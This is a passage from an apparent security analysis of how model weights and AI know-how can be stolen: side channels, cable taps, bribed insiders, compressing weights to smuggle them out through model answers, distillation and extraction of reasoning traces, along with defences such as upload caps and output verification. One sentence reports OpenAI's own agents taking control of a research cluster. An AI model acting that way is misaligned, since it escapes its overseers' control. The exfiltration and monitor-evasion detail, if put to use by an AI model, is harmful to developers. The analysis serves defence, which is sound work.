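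AI mainly helps with the second job, the analysis. Researchers have used deep learning to read encryption keys from radio emissions at a distance. The BarraCUDA team had to reverse-engineer Nvidia's compiled software to learn the order in which it multiplies, and write its own analysis program, which ran five to ten times faster than an existing one. AI agents can now do much of this work. But a thief still has to open the device and hold a probe to the chip to make the recordings, and nothing suggests that AI can make up for missing ones.

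RAND reports that many experts consider it infeasible to leak a whole model through a side channel, but an attacker may need only the key that decrypts the weights. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) uses the emissions of small devices to target the text that a language model reads and writes, which is similar in size to a key. A developer can prevent outsiders from getting close enough for these attacks by keeping strangers several rooms away from its servers.

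An attacker who gets malicious software onto an employee's phone can use its microphone to listen to typing remotely. RAND describes a 2023 study in which a phone's microphone picked up the sound of typing and a program identified the keys with high probability. AI makes both the hacking and the analysis cheaper. The attacker gets a password, which is of little use at a company that also requires hardware security keys.

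RAND's scores for side channels, from 1 for criminal groups to 3 for the most capable states, don't need to change. Research since 2024 mostly supports the experts who thought leaking a whole model this way was infeasible.

### Cables, telephone networks and satellites

Developers copy a model's weights from the place where it was trained to the data centres that serve customers. At an assumed 100 gigabits a second, two terabytes of weights would cross the link in under three minutes. Anyone who could read that link would have the whole model without entering a building or hacking a server. RAND counts capturing weights in transit as one of the few complete attacks on its list.

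Mostly only states can reach such a cable. In the 1970s US Navy divers fitted a recorder to a Soviet military cable on the seabed off Kamchatka, and a submarine had to return repeatedly to collect the tapes. A state can tap a cable much more easily where it comes ashore on the state's own territory. The Snowden documents showed that GCHQ, the British counterpart of the US National Security Agency, was copying traffic from fibre-optic cables that land in Britain, with the cooperation of the companies involved. A government can order a telecom company on its territory to provide access and forbid it to tell anyone. Only RAND's two classes of state attacker have such powers, which is why the scores for wiretaps rise from 2 for criminal groups to 4 and 5 for states.

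The closest precedent for stealing weights by wiretap also comes from Snowden's documents. In 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA and GCHQ were copying data from the private links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's, outside the United States. The companies had treated those links as internal, and much of the traffic on them was unencrypted. Both companies moved to encrypt it.

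Territory is a weaker barrier than it used to be, because the equipment that routes calls and data now consists of computers. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, had broken into at least nine American telecom companies by the end of 2024, according to the White House. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said the hackers had taken call records, the private communications of a limited number of people in government and politics, and information about wiretaps ordered by American courts. China has no legal power over these companies, but the group hacked into their networks from abroad.

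The Salt Typhoon case weakens the idea that AI can't help with interception. In August 2025 the US and allied governments wrote that the group was having considerable success with publicly known flaws, and that they had not seen it use zero-days. AI has made it much easier to turn a known flaw into a working attack. A criminal group can't order a telecom company to open its network, but it may now be able to break into one. Salt Typhoon had a state's resources and probably years to work, so the case doesn't show that a ten-person gang could do the same. It does justify raising the score for criminal groups from 2 to 3 for an average company whose staff still send things unencrypted.

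A listener can intercept satellite traffic without a permit or a break-in from anywhere under the satellite's beam, which can cover a large part of a continent. For *Don't Look Up* (2025), researchers at the University of California, San Diego and the University of Maryland put a consumer dish on a roof in San Diego. With about $800 of equipment, they received signals from 39 satellites. Roughly half of the signals they examined carried unencrypted traffic, including calls and text messages from mobile networks and some military communications. The researchers had to write software to decode the operators' various formats, and AI would shorten that work. Developers don't move terabytes of weights over links of this kind, but a listener might pick up a login code in a text message or a conversation worth following up.

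AI has probably changed how eavesdroppers go through recordings more than how they make them. An agency that recorded thousands of calls used to need people who spoke the language to go through them. Speech recognition and language models can now transcribe, translate and search those recordings, or recordings from a microphone in an office, for very little money. RAND notes that a basic laser microphone, which picks up speech from the vibrations of a surface such as a window, can be built from parts that cost a few dollars. Someone still has to find a spot with a view of the right window, but no longer has to spend weeks listening. None of the sources behind RAND's scores measured how much this saves, and agencies that already scored 4 or 5 would mostly be able to listen to more targets.

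### What encryption leaves for an eavesdropper

If the developer encrypts the weights before they leave the machine, someone tapping the cable gets two terabytes of data they can't read. Nobody knows a way to break well-implemented modern encryption by computing alone, and AI has not changed that. An eavesdropper could store the data and wait for quantum computers that might break the method the two ends use to agree on a key, but by then the model would probably be worth little. Encrypting the weights in transit costs little compared with guarding thousands of kilometres of cable, so a developer has no good reason to leave any link unencrypted.

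Companies tend to overlook short links. The ones Google overlooked ran between its own buildings. *Confidential LLM Inference* notes that H100 chips exchange data unencrypted over the cables inside a server, though an attacker would have to be in the data centre to tap them. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, the processor protects data only in its own memory, so ordinary encryption software has to protect data sent to the network or to storage. If an engineer forgets to turn that software on for one backup, the data in that backup is unprotected.

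Even when a line is encrypted, the size and timing of a transfer can reveal to an eavesdropper which data centres hold a new model and when it arrived, which may help a thief choose a target. Errors in the encryption software are a greater risk, because some could let an attacker read traffic without breaking the encryption algorithms. In a library as closely watched as OpenSSL, though, defenders have probably found most of these errors before attackers could.

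Otherwise the weights are readable only on the machines at either end of the line, which hold the key. To steal them there, a thief has to hack one of those machines or find someone who is allowed to use it.

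## Bribed, coerced and disloyal insiders

An employee with access to the weights does not need to exploit a software flaw, forge a pass or tap a cable to steal them. A thief can bribe or threaten such an employee into helping, and sometimes an employee decides to steal without being prompted.

### What it costs to recruit someone

Intelligence services and criminals go through roughly the same steps to recruit an insider.

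| Step | What it takes | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting people with access | Hours of reading profiles, papers and talks | Most of the work |
| Assessing them | Weeks or months of contact, to learn about debts, grievances and loyalties | Much of the reading and chatting |
| Making the proposal | Somebody who accepts that the employee may go to the police | Wording and translation |
| Paying or pressing them | Money, or a threat the employee believes | Almost nothing |
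| Handling them afterwards | Regular contact and reassurance for as long as the theft takes | Translation and routine messages |

Court cases give some idea of the price of bribing an insider. In 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, travelled to Nevada and offered a Tesla employee $1 million to install malicious software on the company's network. The employee reported him, and Kriuchkov pleaded guilty the following year. AI could have written his messages, but he would still have needed the million dollars and risked being reported.

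Other insiders cost much less. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), mentions the US Navy sailors whom the FBI arrested in 2023 for passing information to China. One of them, Wenheng Zhao, took about $15,000 in bribes and went to prison for 27 months. The study also cites Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who spied because of her political views.

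Staff at AI companies have more to lose than a sailor. Suppose, as an invented example, that an engineer expects to earn another $5 million from the company and sees a 30% chance of getting caught. The expected loss is $1.5 million before counting the risk of prison, which is more than the entire $1 million budget RAND assumes for a criminal group. A technician who expects to earn $600,000 would have an expected loss of $180,000 at the same risk, which a gang could afford to cover, and AI does not change either expected loss.

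Extortion uses a threat instead of money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe attackers who persuade someone to do a small improper favour and then threaten to expose it. AI probably helps more with extortion than with bribery, because a model can search years of stolen private messages for something the employee wants to hide. But a threat to harm an employee's relatives works only if the attacker could plausibly reach them, which is easiest for a state that controls their home country.

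### RAND's scores for insiders

Nevo and colleagues gave these scores in 2024 to the three human routes that work through individual employees.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Threatening an employee (extortion) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting the attacker's own person hired (candidate placement) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

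RAND's score for bribes and extortion rises from 1 for lone professionals to 4 for criminal groups (OC3), the only three-point rise between neighboring classes on its list of routes. The main reason is probably that OC3 also includes employees acting on their own, and each score describes the attacker in the class who is best suited to the route. An employee with a grievance may need neither a bribe nor a threat. The score for candidate placement stays at 1 for OC3, which fits this explanation because that route is no use to someone who already works at the company. The 4 is therefore weak evidence that an outside gang could bribe an engineer 60 to 80% of the time.

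### Recruiters who can write to everyone

Finding people to approach took little effort even before language models. In 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in the UK through professional networking sites. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020 to working for Chinese intelligence, had advertised jobs at a fake consulting firm and received more than 400 CVs, most of them from Americans with security clearances.

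AI could take over more of the conversation that follows. In Gressel and colleagues' small test, an AI that had texted with people for a week got more of them to comply with a request than a human did. A recruiter with such a tool could stay in touch with hundreds of employees, but any of them might report the proposal. The next table uses invented figures, with one employee in 500 agreeing to steal and one in 20 reporting the approach.

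| Employees who receive the proposal | Chance that at least one agrees | Chance that at least one reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 64% |
| 100 | 18% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 86% | practically 100% |

Sending the proposal to more people is therefore a poor use of AI, because the company hears about it long before the recruiter is likely to find a willing employee. AI would help more if it could first identify the people most likely to agree. The recruiter could start with an offer of paid consulting, which is not a crime and which few people would report. Suppose months of harmless conversation let the recruiter choose 20 people who each have a 1 in 20 chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one of the 20 agrees would rise from 4% to 64%, while the risk of a report would stay the same. This gain is speculative, because nobody appears to have tested whether an AI can judge from a conversation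 who would betray an employer, but it is still the most plausible way for AI to make recruitment much easier.

Criminals can also advertise for willing employees. In March 2022 the hacking group LAPSUS$ used Telegram to invite staff of telecom, software and games companies to sell it remote access. Microsoft, one of the group's victims, confirmed that LAPSUS$ had paid employees of its targets for credentials. In 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's hacks. Posting an advertisement takes almost no labour, so AI can save a gang very little, and the gang must still pay whoever answers.

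AI also helps applicants invent a CV or disguise their face and voice in a remote interview, as North Korean IT workers have done. The score of 1 for criminal groups on candidate placement is therefore probably too low for employers that hire people they have never met in person.

One could argue for a bribery score of 2 for lone professionals targeting an average company, where poorly paid support staff may have useful access and $10,000 is a tempting sum. The other scores for bribes and extortion can stay the same, because states benefit most when AI makes conversation easier, and RAND already gives them a 4 and a 5.

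### Linwei Ding

The best-documented insider theft from an AI developer was by Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. As far as the evidence at trial showed, no one recruited him to steal. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023, then downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left. The files described Google's AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer for training models. The charges did not involve model weights.

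Prosecutors alleged in 2025 that Ding had taken more than 1,000 files. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that they spoke of more than 500 at the trial. Around the time the uploads began, Ding was discussing a senior job at a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. The Wire China (2026), which sent a reporter to the trial, describes him pitching a product to investors in Beijing that November. Prosecutors said an intern used his badge while he was away so that he would seem to be in the office.

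In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade secret counts stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions cover five Chinese entities (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

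Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)). Even if that is true, Ding had the documents on his own computer when he left. No outsider appears to have paid him for them, so cheaper recruiting of insiders would have made no difference.

The sentence also shows that the legal risk can be small. Each trade secret count carries up to ten years, but the standard sentencing range for Ding was zero to six months, and the judge went above it. A court might treat the theft of a frontier model's weights more severely, but no case has tested this.

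The other public cases at AI companies are weaker evidence. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, claiming that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. Those are only xAI's claims. The charge against an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device does not allege trade secret theft. Neither case is evidence that anyone took weights.

### Secrets that fit in someone's head

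Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied the theft of "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They list 44 ways to steal them, six of which are new. The new ones include the use of former employees and elicitation, in which an attacker steers a friendly conversation until the other person reveals sensitive information. Twenty specialists contributed, three of whom had expertise in human intelligence. Half of the twenty contributed at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025.

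The participants named human intelligence as their greatest concern. They rated it, together with weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. This need not contradict the 1s that amateurs and lone professionals received for bribery in 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees, social engineering, leaked credentials, misconfigurations and poisoned software as routes open even to amateurs, but not bribery or extortion. An amateur can, for example, get a researcher talking at a conference by buying them a drink.

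The ratings are also coarse. The specialists answered yes or no to whether a route was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high rating may therefore show only that most specialists thought a route could work, not how often it would.

An insight is also much smaller than a set of weights. The more than 2,000 pages covered in Ding's trial would be about six megabytes of plain text at 3,000 characters a page, and two terabytes of weights is more than 300,000 times as much. Some insights are so small that a researcher could explain one in a half-hour call. When an employee leaves, the company can close their account but cannot remove what they remember. An insider who wants the weights must act on the company's own machines, where the company can record or block the attempt, and limits on copying data out apply to employees as much as to hackers.

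The two kinds of theft also have different benefits. Stolen weights can be run immediately but provide only that one model, while a stolen training method can improve every later model for someone with the computers, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which gives rivals a strong reason to want such methods.

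What former employees know can still help with stealing weights. They may remember the model's architecture, where the company keeps old checkpoints, who approves access requests, and which systems nobody watches closely.

### Insiders who use AI

AI makes a disloyal employee more dangerous by shortening the search for valuable material and supplying hacking skills the employee lacks.

Ding spent almost a year collecting files, but an employee with an AI assistant that can read the company's documents might find the same material in an afternoon. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants with access to a whole codebase can show people work they aren't allowed to open, because the assistant has wider permissions than they do. In 2025 researchers found a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat, named CamoLeak, that let outsiders extract code and passwords from private projects. Such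 an assistant is unlikely to expose the weights themselves, but it might reveal a forgotten copy or a working key.

A company can largely prevent this by giving the assistant only the permissions of the person using it. It can also log the questions, since an employee who asks where the checkpoints are without a reason to know leaves clearer evidence than one who browses through folders.

Hacking help is harder to control, because an employee can get it from a model that the company doesn't run. Cutting access to weights from 1,000 people to 20 protects the company only if the other 980 can't get past the limits on their accounts. Few of them could have done that before, but now Claude Code can solve hacking challenges for a few dollars each, and an employee can start an agent from inside the network with a valid account. OpenAI's own agents had that advantage when they took control of one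 of its research clusters in July 2026. Hacking help probably raises the insider threat more than any saving on recruitment does. It also makes recruitment easier, because junior employees become worth bribing.

### Software that watches the staff

Companies can use the same technology to look for insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection, and from the third level up they recommend software that learns each employee's normal behaviour and flags deviations from it. At the fourth level, they would combine building-entry records, travel, unusual meetings and the content of messages. Such a system might have caught the trick with Ding's badge, since his badge and laptop could have appeared on different continents on the same day.

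Monitoring software is much more useful when fewer people have access, because almost everyone it watches is honest and false alarms add up in a large group. Suppose that each month the software flags a thief 90% of the time and an honest employee 1% of the time (invented figures). If 1,000 employees have access and one is a thief, it flags about ten honest people a month, so only about one alarm in twelve points to the thief. If only 20 people have access, it flags an honest person about twice a year, and in a month when one of the 20 is stealing, more than four alarms in five point to the thief.

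AI may reduce the work of sorting through false alarms. A model can check a flagged employee's recent activity for an innocent explanation, such as a change of projects last week that would account for the unfamiliar files. Neither RAND study measured how well this works. Somebody must also act on the model's findings. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an accurate alert.

Some of the older measures on RAND's list need no AI. One requires two people to be present for the most sensitive access, and another requires staff in powerful roles to take holidays so that a replacement can notice anything odd. A bribed employee then has to recruit a colleague too, and AI does little to make that safer.

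The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted agreed that monitoring for insider threats matters, but disagreed strongly about measures that slow research or change a company's culture. Heavy surveillance could drive out good researchers or create the kind of grievance that recruiters look for. It could also produce a database of employees' relationships, travel and private messages, which would give an extortionist most of what they need. A hacker who stole the database could have an AI read it overnight.

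## Getting the weights out, and copying a model through its interface

An insider may be able to carry a copy of the weights out by hand. If the building is secure, any other thief has to send them out through the data centre's internet connection, according to *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*. Hacking, phishing and poisoned packages all end with this step.

The time needed to send the weights out is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each is a one-terabyte file, which takes about 116 days to send at 100 kilobytes a second. Compressing the file to a quarter of its size first cuts this to 29 days. Over an unrestricted line of 10 gigabits a second, the uncompressed file takes 13 minutes.

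A limit on outgoing traffic has to cap the total for the whole data centre. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and leaks a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server. If the only limit were 100 kilobytes a second on each server, the theft would take about 17 minutes.

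### How small the file can get

Companies commonly compress their models two- or fourfold to run them more cheaply. They rarely go much further because the compressed model has to keep answering customers quickly and well. A thief can compress the model further, because a badly damaged copy can be repaired later. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how much smaller the file can get when such repair is possible.

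They assumed the attacker already controls a server that answers customers and can read the weights there, but can't enter the building. The company inspects outgoing traffic and allows only as much as customers need. The attacker therefore has to send the weights out inside the model's ordinary answers to accounts the attacker controls. The company has a fixed chance of noticing each day, and a partial copy is worth far less than a complete one.

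To compress a model, the researchers split its weights into small groups and replaced each group with a reference to a similar entry in a shared list. After decompressing the model, they trained it a little more to repair the damage. They tested two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score before | MMLU score after |
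|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion weights | 2.03 | 8 times | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion weights | 1.15 | 14 times | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion weights | 0.58 | 28 times | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion weights | 3.01 | 5 times | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion weights | 2.26 | 7 times | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion weights | 1.5 | 11 times | 70.5 | 48.5 |

Brown and colleagues' main result is the second row, which they describe as sixteenfold compression with a loss of 1.6 points on MMLU. The repair training used a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of what Alibaba used to train the original model. The same training on random weights left the MMLU score at chance, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file. But MMLU understates the damage. On ordinary web text, the repaired model gave the correct next token about a third less probability, on average,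 than the original did.

The larger model lost between 5 and 22 points. It got only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as much as the smaller one, so the results don't show whether larger models are harder to compress. At the two milder settings, an existing method called AQLM did about as well.

Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress, and suggest that Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, might shrink 160-fold. They base this only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and didn't test whether the compressed model still gives useful answers.

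All these reductions are measured from 16 bits per weight. If a company already stores its model at 8 bits per weight, the reduction is half as large. Compressing the one-terabyte example to 1.15 bits per weight makes it seven times smaller, which cuts the transfer time from 116 days to 17.

### From file size to days

Brown and colleagues calculate the number of days a theft takes as

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

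Here *M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* the fraction that remains after compression, *E* the number of bits each account receives in a day, *N* the number of accounts the attacker controls, and *s* the share of those bits that can carry stolen data. If the company has a chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, the attacker finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each (3.6 terabytes), 200,000 accounts, a usable share of one tenth, 32-fold compression and a 0.1% chance of detection each day. The next table applies the formula to the four kinds of service they considered.

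| What each account receives per day | Days for the full file | Days when compressed | Chance of success, full file | Chance of success, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 | 188 | 0.2% | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 | 3.7 | 89% | 99.6% |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 | 0.2 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 0.2 | under 0.01 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

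The second row matches their main claim that compression cuts the time from months to days. The first row is more useful to defenders because a company can choose to meet its conditions. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce images, speech and video, so that only text has to leave the machines holding the language model's weights.

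The assumptions mostly favour the attacker. The figures for accounts and usable share are upper limits, and 32-fold compression exceeds anything in the Qwen2 tests, where the small model had already lost eight points at 28-fold. The chance of detection is a guess, and it doesn't rise when the attacker sends more, a limitation Brown and colleagues acknowledge. If the chance of detection were 1% a day, the chance of success in the compressed, text-only case would fall from 83% to 15%.

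### Limits on traffic, copies and unexplained output

The simplest defence is to cap the total amount of data that leaves the building. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed setting the cap so low that even an attacker in full control of the servers couldn't get the weights out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes, however they got in. The idea works only if the company's normal traffic isn't much larger than the weights. A reply under Greenblatt's post describes this as a core assumption that is reasonably likely to hold for a company's best model.

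Text compresses well, so a company can shrink its answers before sending them and lower the cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes having the strongest model answer only short questions from a weaker one, which then writes the full text for the customer. The argument relies on weights being harder to compress than text. That is true of an exact copy, but Brown and colleagues show that a thief who accepts an inexact copy can narrow the gap.

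Some of RAND's experts thought rate limits were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to normal business. RAND wants the limits enforced in hardware at SL4, so that an attacker who controls the server's software can't switch them off.

A cap on one set of servers doesn't help if another copy of the weights sits on a research machine with an ordinary connection. This is a reason to keep fewer copies, and RAND's security levels include tracking copies across a company's networks from SL2 upwards. But a popular model has to run on many machines, so the number of copies can't fall below the number needed to serve customers.

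Another defence is to check whether the model generated what the server sends. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but a starting number called a seed determines the randomness. A second, trusted server with the same model, question and seed can therefore recompute almost every choice. Small differences between machines can cause a few mismatches, but any others are suspicious. Checking takes less computing time than generating because a model processes existing text three to ten times faster than it produces new text.

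Rinberg and colleagues tested this on open-weight models of 3 to 30 billion weights. With the largest model, less than 0.5% of the information in the output could still carry stolen data, and false alarms stayed below 1%. With that limit on stolen data, taking a one-terabyte model from a company that sends out a terabyte a day would take over 200 days instead of one. Compressing the model to a seventh of its size would cut this to about 29 days.

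The method needs a checking server that the thief doesn't control, and it covers only data that leaves in the model's answers. It also assumes that the model isn't built to reveal its own weights. But it catches ordinary software faults as well as theft, which gives a company a reason to pay for it even if nobody attacks.

Brown and colleagues tested three other defences. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Periodically rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together, worked less well than hoped. They could undo the rearrangement for a single layer, though recovering a whole model was much harder. The most successful defence was a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when the company made that copy. It can show which server a stolen model came from, but it can't get the model back.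 The watermark took a tenth of a second to add to one layer and survived further training, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it.

### How much AI speeds up the last step

AI can help with *c* in the formula because compression is software. An agent could write the code, try many settings, run the repair training and adjust to any limits it found. None of these studies measured how much time that saves, and Murray and colleagues ranked exfiltration among the tactics that gained less from AI.

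If a company caps its output at 100 kilobytes a second, thieves can't send data out faster than that, however skilled they are. But as more customers use AI agents that work all day, their normal traffic will grow well beyond ten pages each, and the company will have to raise its cap. The higher cap may help thieves more than better compression does.

Accounts are the other bottleneck. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI found a cluster of more than 15,000 users trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. That is large for a known campaign, but less than a tenth of the 200,000 accounts in Brown and colleagues' scenario. With 15,000 accounts, the compressed, text-only theft would take about seven years instead of 188 days.

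Rinberg and colleagues point out that a slowly stolen model may have lost its value by the time the last piece arrives. If the best open-weight models stay about four months behind the leading American ones, a thief who needs 200 days to steal today's best model could download a similar model for free about 80 days before finishing.

### Copying what a model does

A company can't cap its traffic at zero, because it sells the model's answers. Two of RAND's AI-specific routes, model extraction and model distillation, use those answers instead of breaking in. From OC1 to OC5, RAND scored extraction 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and distillation 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3.

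Model extraction is an attempt to work out a model's weights from its answers. Brown and colleagues cite a 2016 study that recovered the exact weights of a logistic classifier, a very simple model, and a 2024 study that recovered one model's exact final layer. Extracting all the weights of a frontier model would be limited by the amount of data sent out, as sending the file is, because answers can't reveal more information about the weights than they contain. An account that receives ten pages a day gets about 30 kilobytes, so a terabyte would take at least 33 million account-days. The real number would be far higher because most text is predictable.

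Distillation does not yield the original model's weights. The new model, called the student, has its own weights and often a different design. Brown and colleagues note that it usually performs significantly worse than the original. The copier also needs a model to start from and computers to train it.

Distillation is attractive because it needs so little data. A billion tokens is roughly four gigabytes of text, or 0.4% of the one-terabyte file, and the company sends it willingly. Much smaller amounts can also be useful. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for a version of Alibaba's Qwen, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, which summarises a Reuters investigation.

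In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly buy premium subscriptions in bulk, share them among developers, and use resellers that hide where the requests come from. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

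How much of China's progress is due to distillation is disputed. Mediafax reports that sources in the Chinese industry also credit better algorithms and designs. Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended distillation as an important principle of open-source AI.

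Using many accounts lets a campaign keep the number of requests from each one low. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users on two days in July, about four each. Anthropic described Moonshot relaying almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, or five to six a day from each. An ordinary customer could send that many, so a limit on each account, which RAND recommends from SL3, would not have caught either campaign. The agencies therefore ask AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they see.

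### Hidden reasoning that could be reused

Many models write notes, called reasoning traces, as they work through a problem before answering. Companies usually show customers only a summary, because the full traces make better training material than the answers do. To avoid storing the traces, a company may send the customer an encrypted copy, which the customer sends back with the next request.

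*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026) showed that these encrypted copies could be reused. The researchers got weaker models from the same company to reveal a stronger model's notes without breaking the encryption. The flaw affected Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have all since changed their systems. The researchers also found that Kimi K3's reasoning on some prompts was strikingly similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but wrote that this "cannot causally establish distillation". Models from DeepSeek and the American company Thinking Machines didn't show the same similarity to Claude.

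OpenAI's August fix was incomplete. In October the security company Xint reported that outsiders could still recover the notes through a feature for condensing long conversations. OpenAI fixed this on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Xint argued that the flaw made large-scale distillation possible, but didn't report training a model on what it recovered.

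The reasoning traces may be less valuable than these efforts suggest. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model, one on exact traces and one on what ordinary users see. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the copy trained on exact traces usually did better at the start. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power OpenAI tested, and fell behind with less. The traces may still matter to a weight thief because developers often publish logs that contain them, and the August paper showed that such traces could reveal passwords and keys.

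### Which scores fit now

Defences against distillation have improved, at least by the companies' own measurements. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks on protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic said in October that new measures had cut the data harvested from Claude by about 90 to 99%, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. But protecting a model's reasoning doesn't stop others from training on its answers. The same article cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on Astra's outputs for models they released that month.

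The agencies recommend secretly giving worse answers to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs of distillation, such as use around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately. An honest company that runs agents overnight could look much the same. If the provider mistakes such a company for a distiller, a paying customer gets worse answers without knowing why.

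RAND's scores for extraction can stay the same, since the published results are still far from recovering a complete frontier model. For distillation, every score should be 1 if success means getting closer to the weights. If success means training a useful student model, and the agencies are right about the six companies, a score of 4 fits both classes of state attacker better than 2 and 3. Criminal groups could rise from 2 to 3, but a $1 million budget has to cover queries, accounts and training. A lone professional might copy a narrow skill for $10,000, but not a frontier model.

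AI is probably not the main reason for these higher scores. It can write the questions, sort the answers and switch between accounts, but the distillers still have to pay for the tokens and the computers. As with package registries, requiring strong proof of identity would make each new account expensive, even for a distiller with plenty of AI.

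## How cheaper hacking changes the attacker categories and the choice of route

An attacker in any of RAND's five operational capacity classes can, by definition, do everything that attackers in the lower classes can do. RAND calls this single scale a simplification, because attackers differ separately in money, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access. The simplification probably did little harm while these resources tended to go together, since a group that could pay for better hackers could usually also pay larger bribes. AI makes hacking skill cheap but leaves most other resources at their old price, so an attacker can now be strong in hacking and weak in the rest.

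The next table sets the 2024 scores beside rough estimates of what AI has done to them, for attacks on an average company.

| Route | Lone professional (OC2), 2024 | OC2 with AI | Criminal group (OC3), 2024 | OC3 with AI | Standard state operation (OC4), 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a single zero-day | 2 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Expanding access from a first foothold | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
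| Code built into the company's product | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Evading physical access control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
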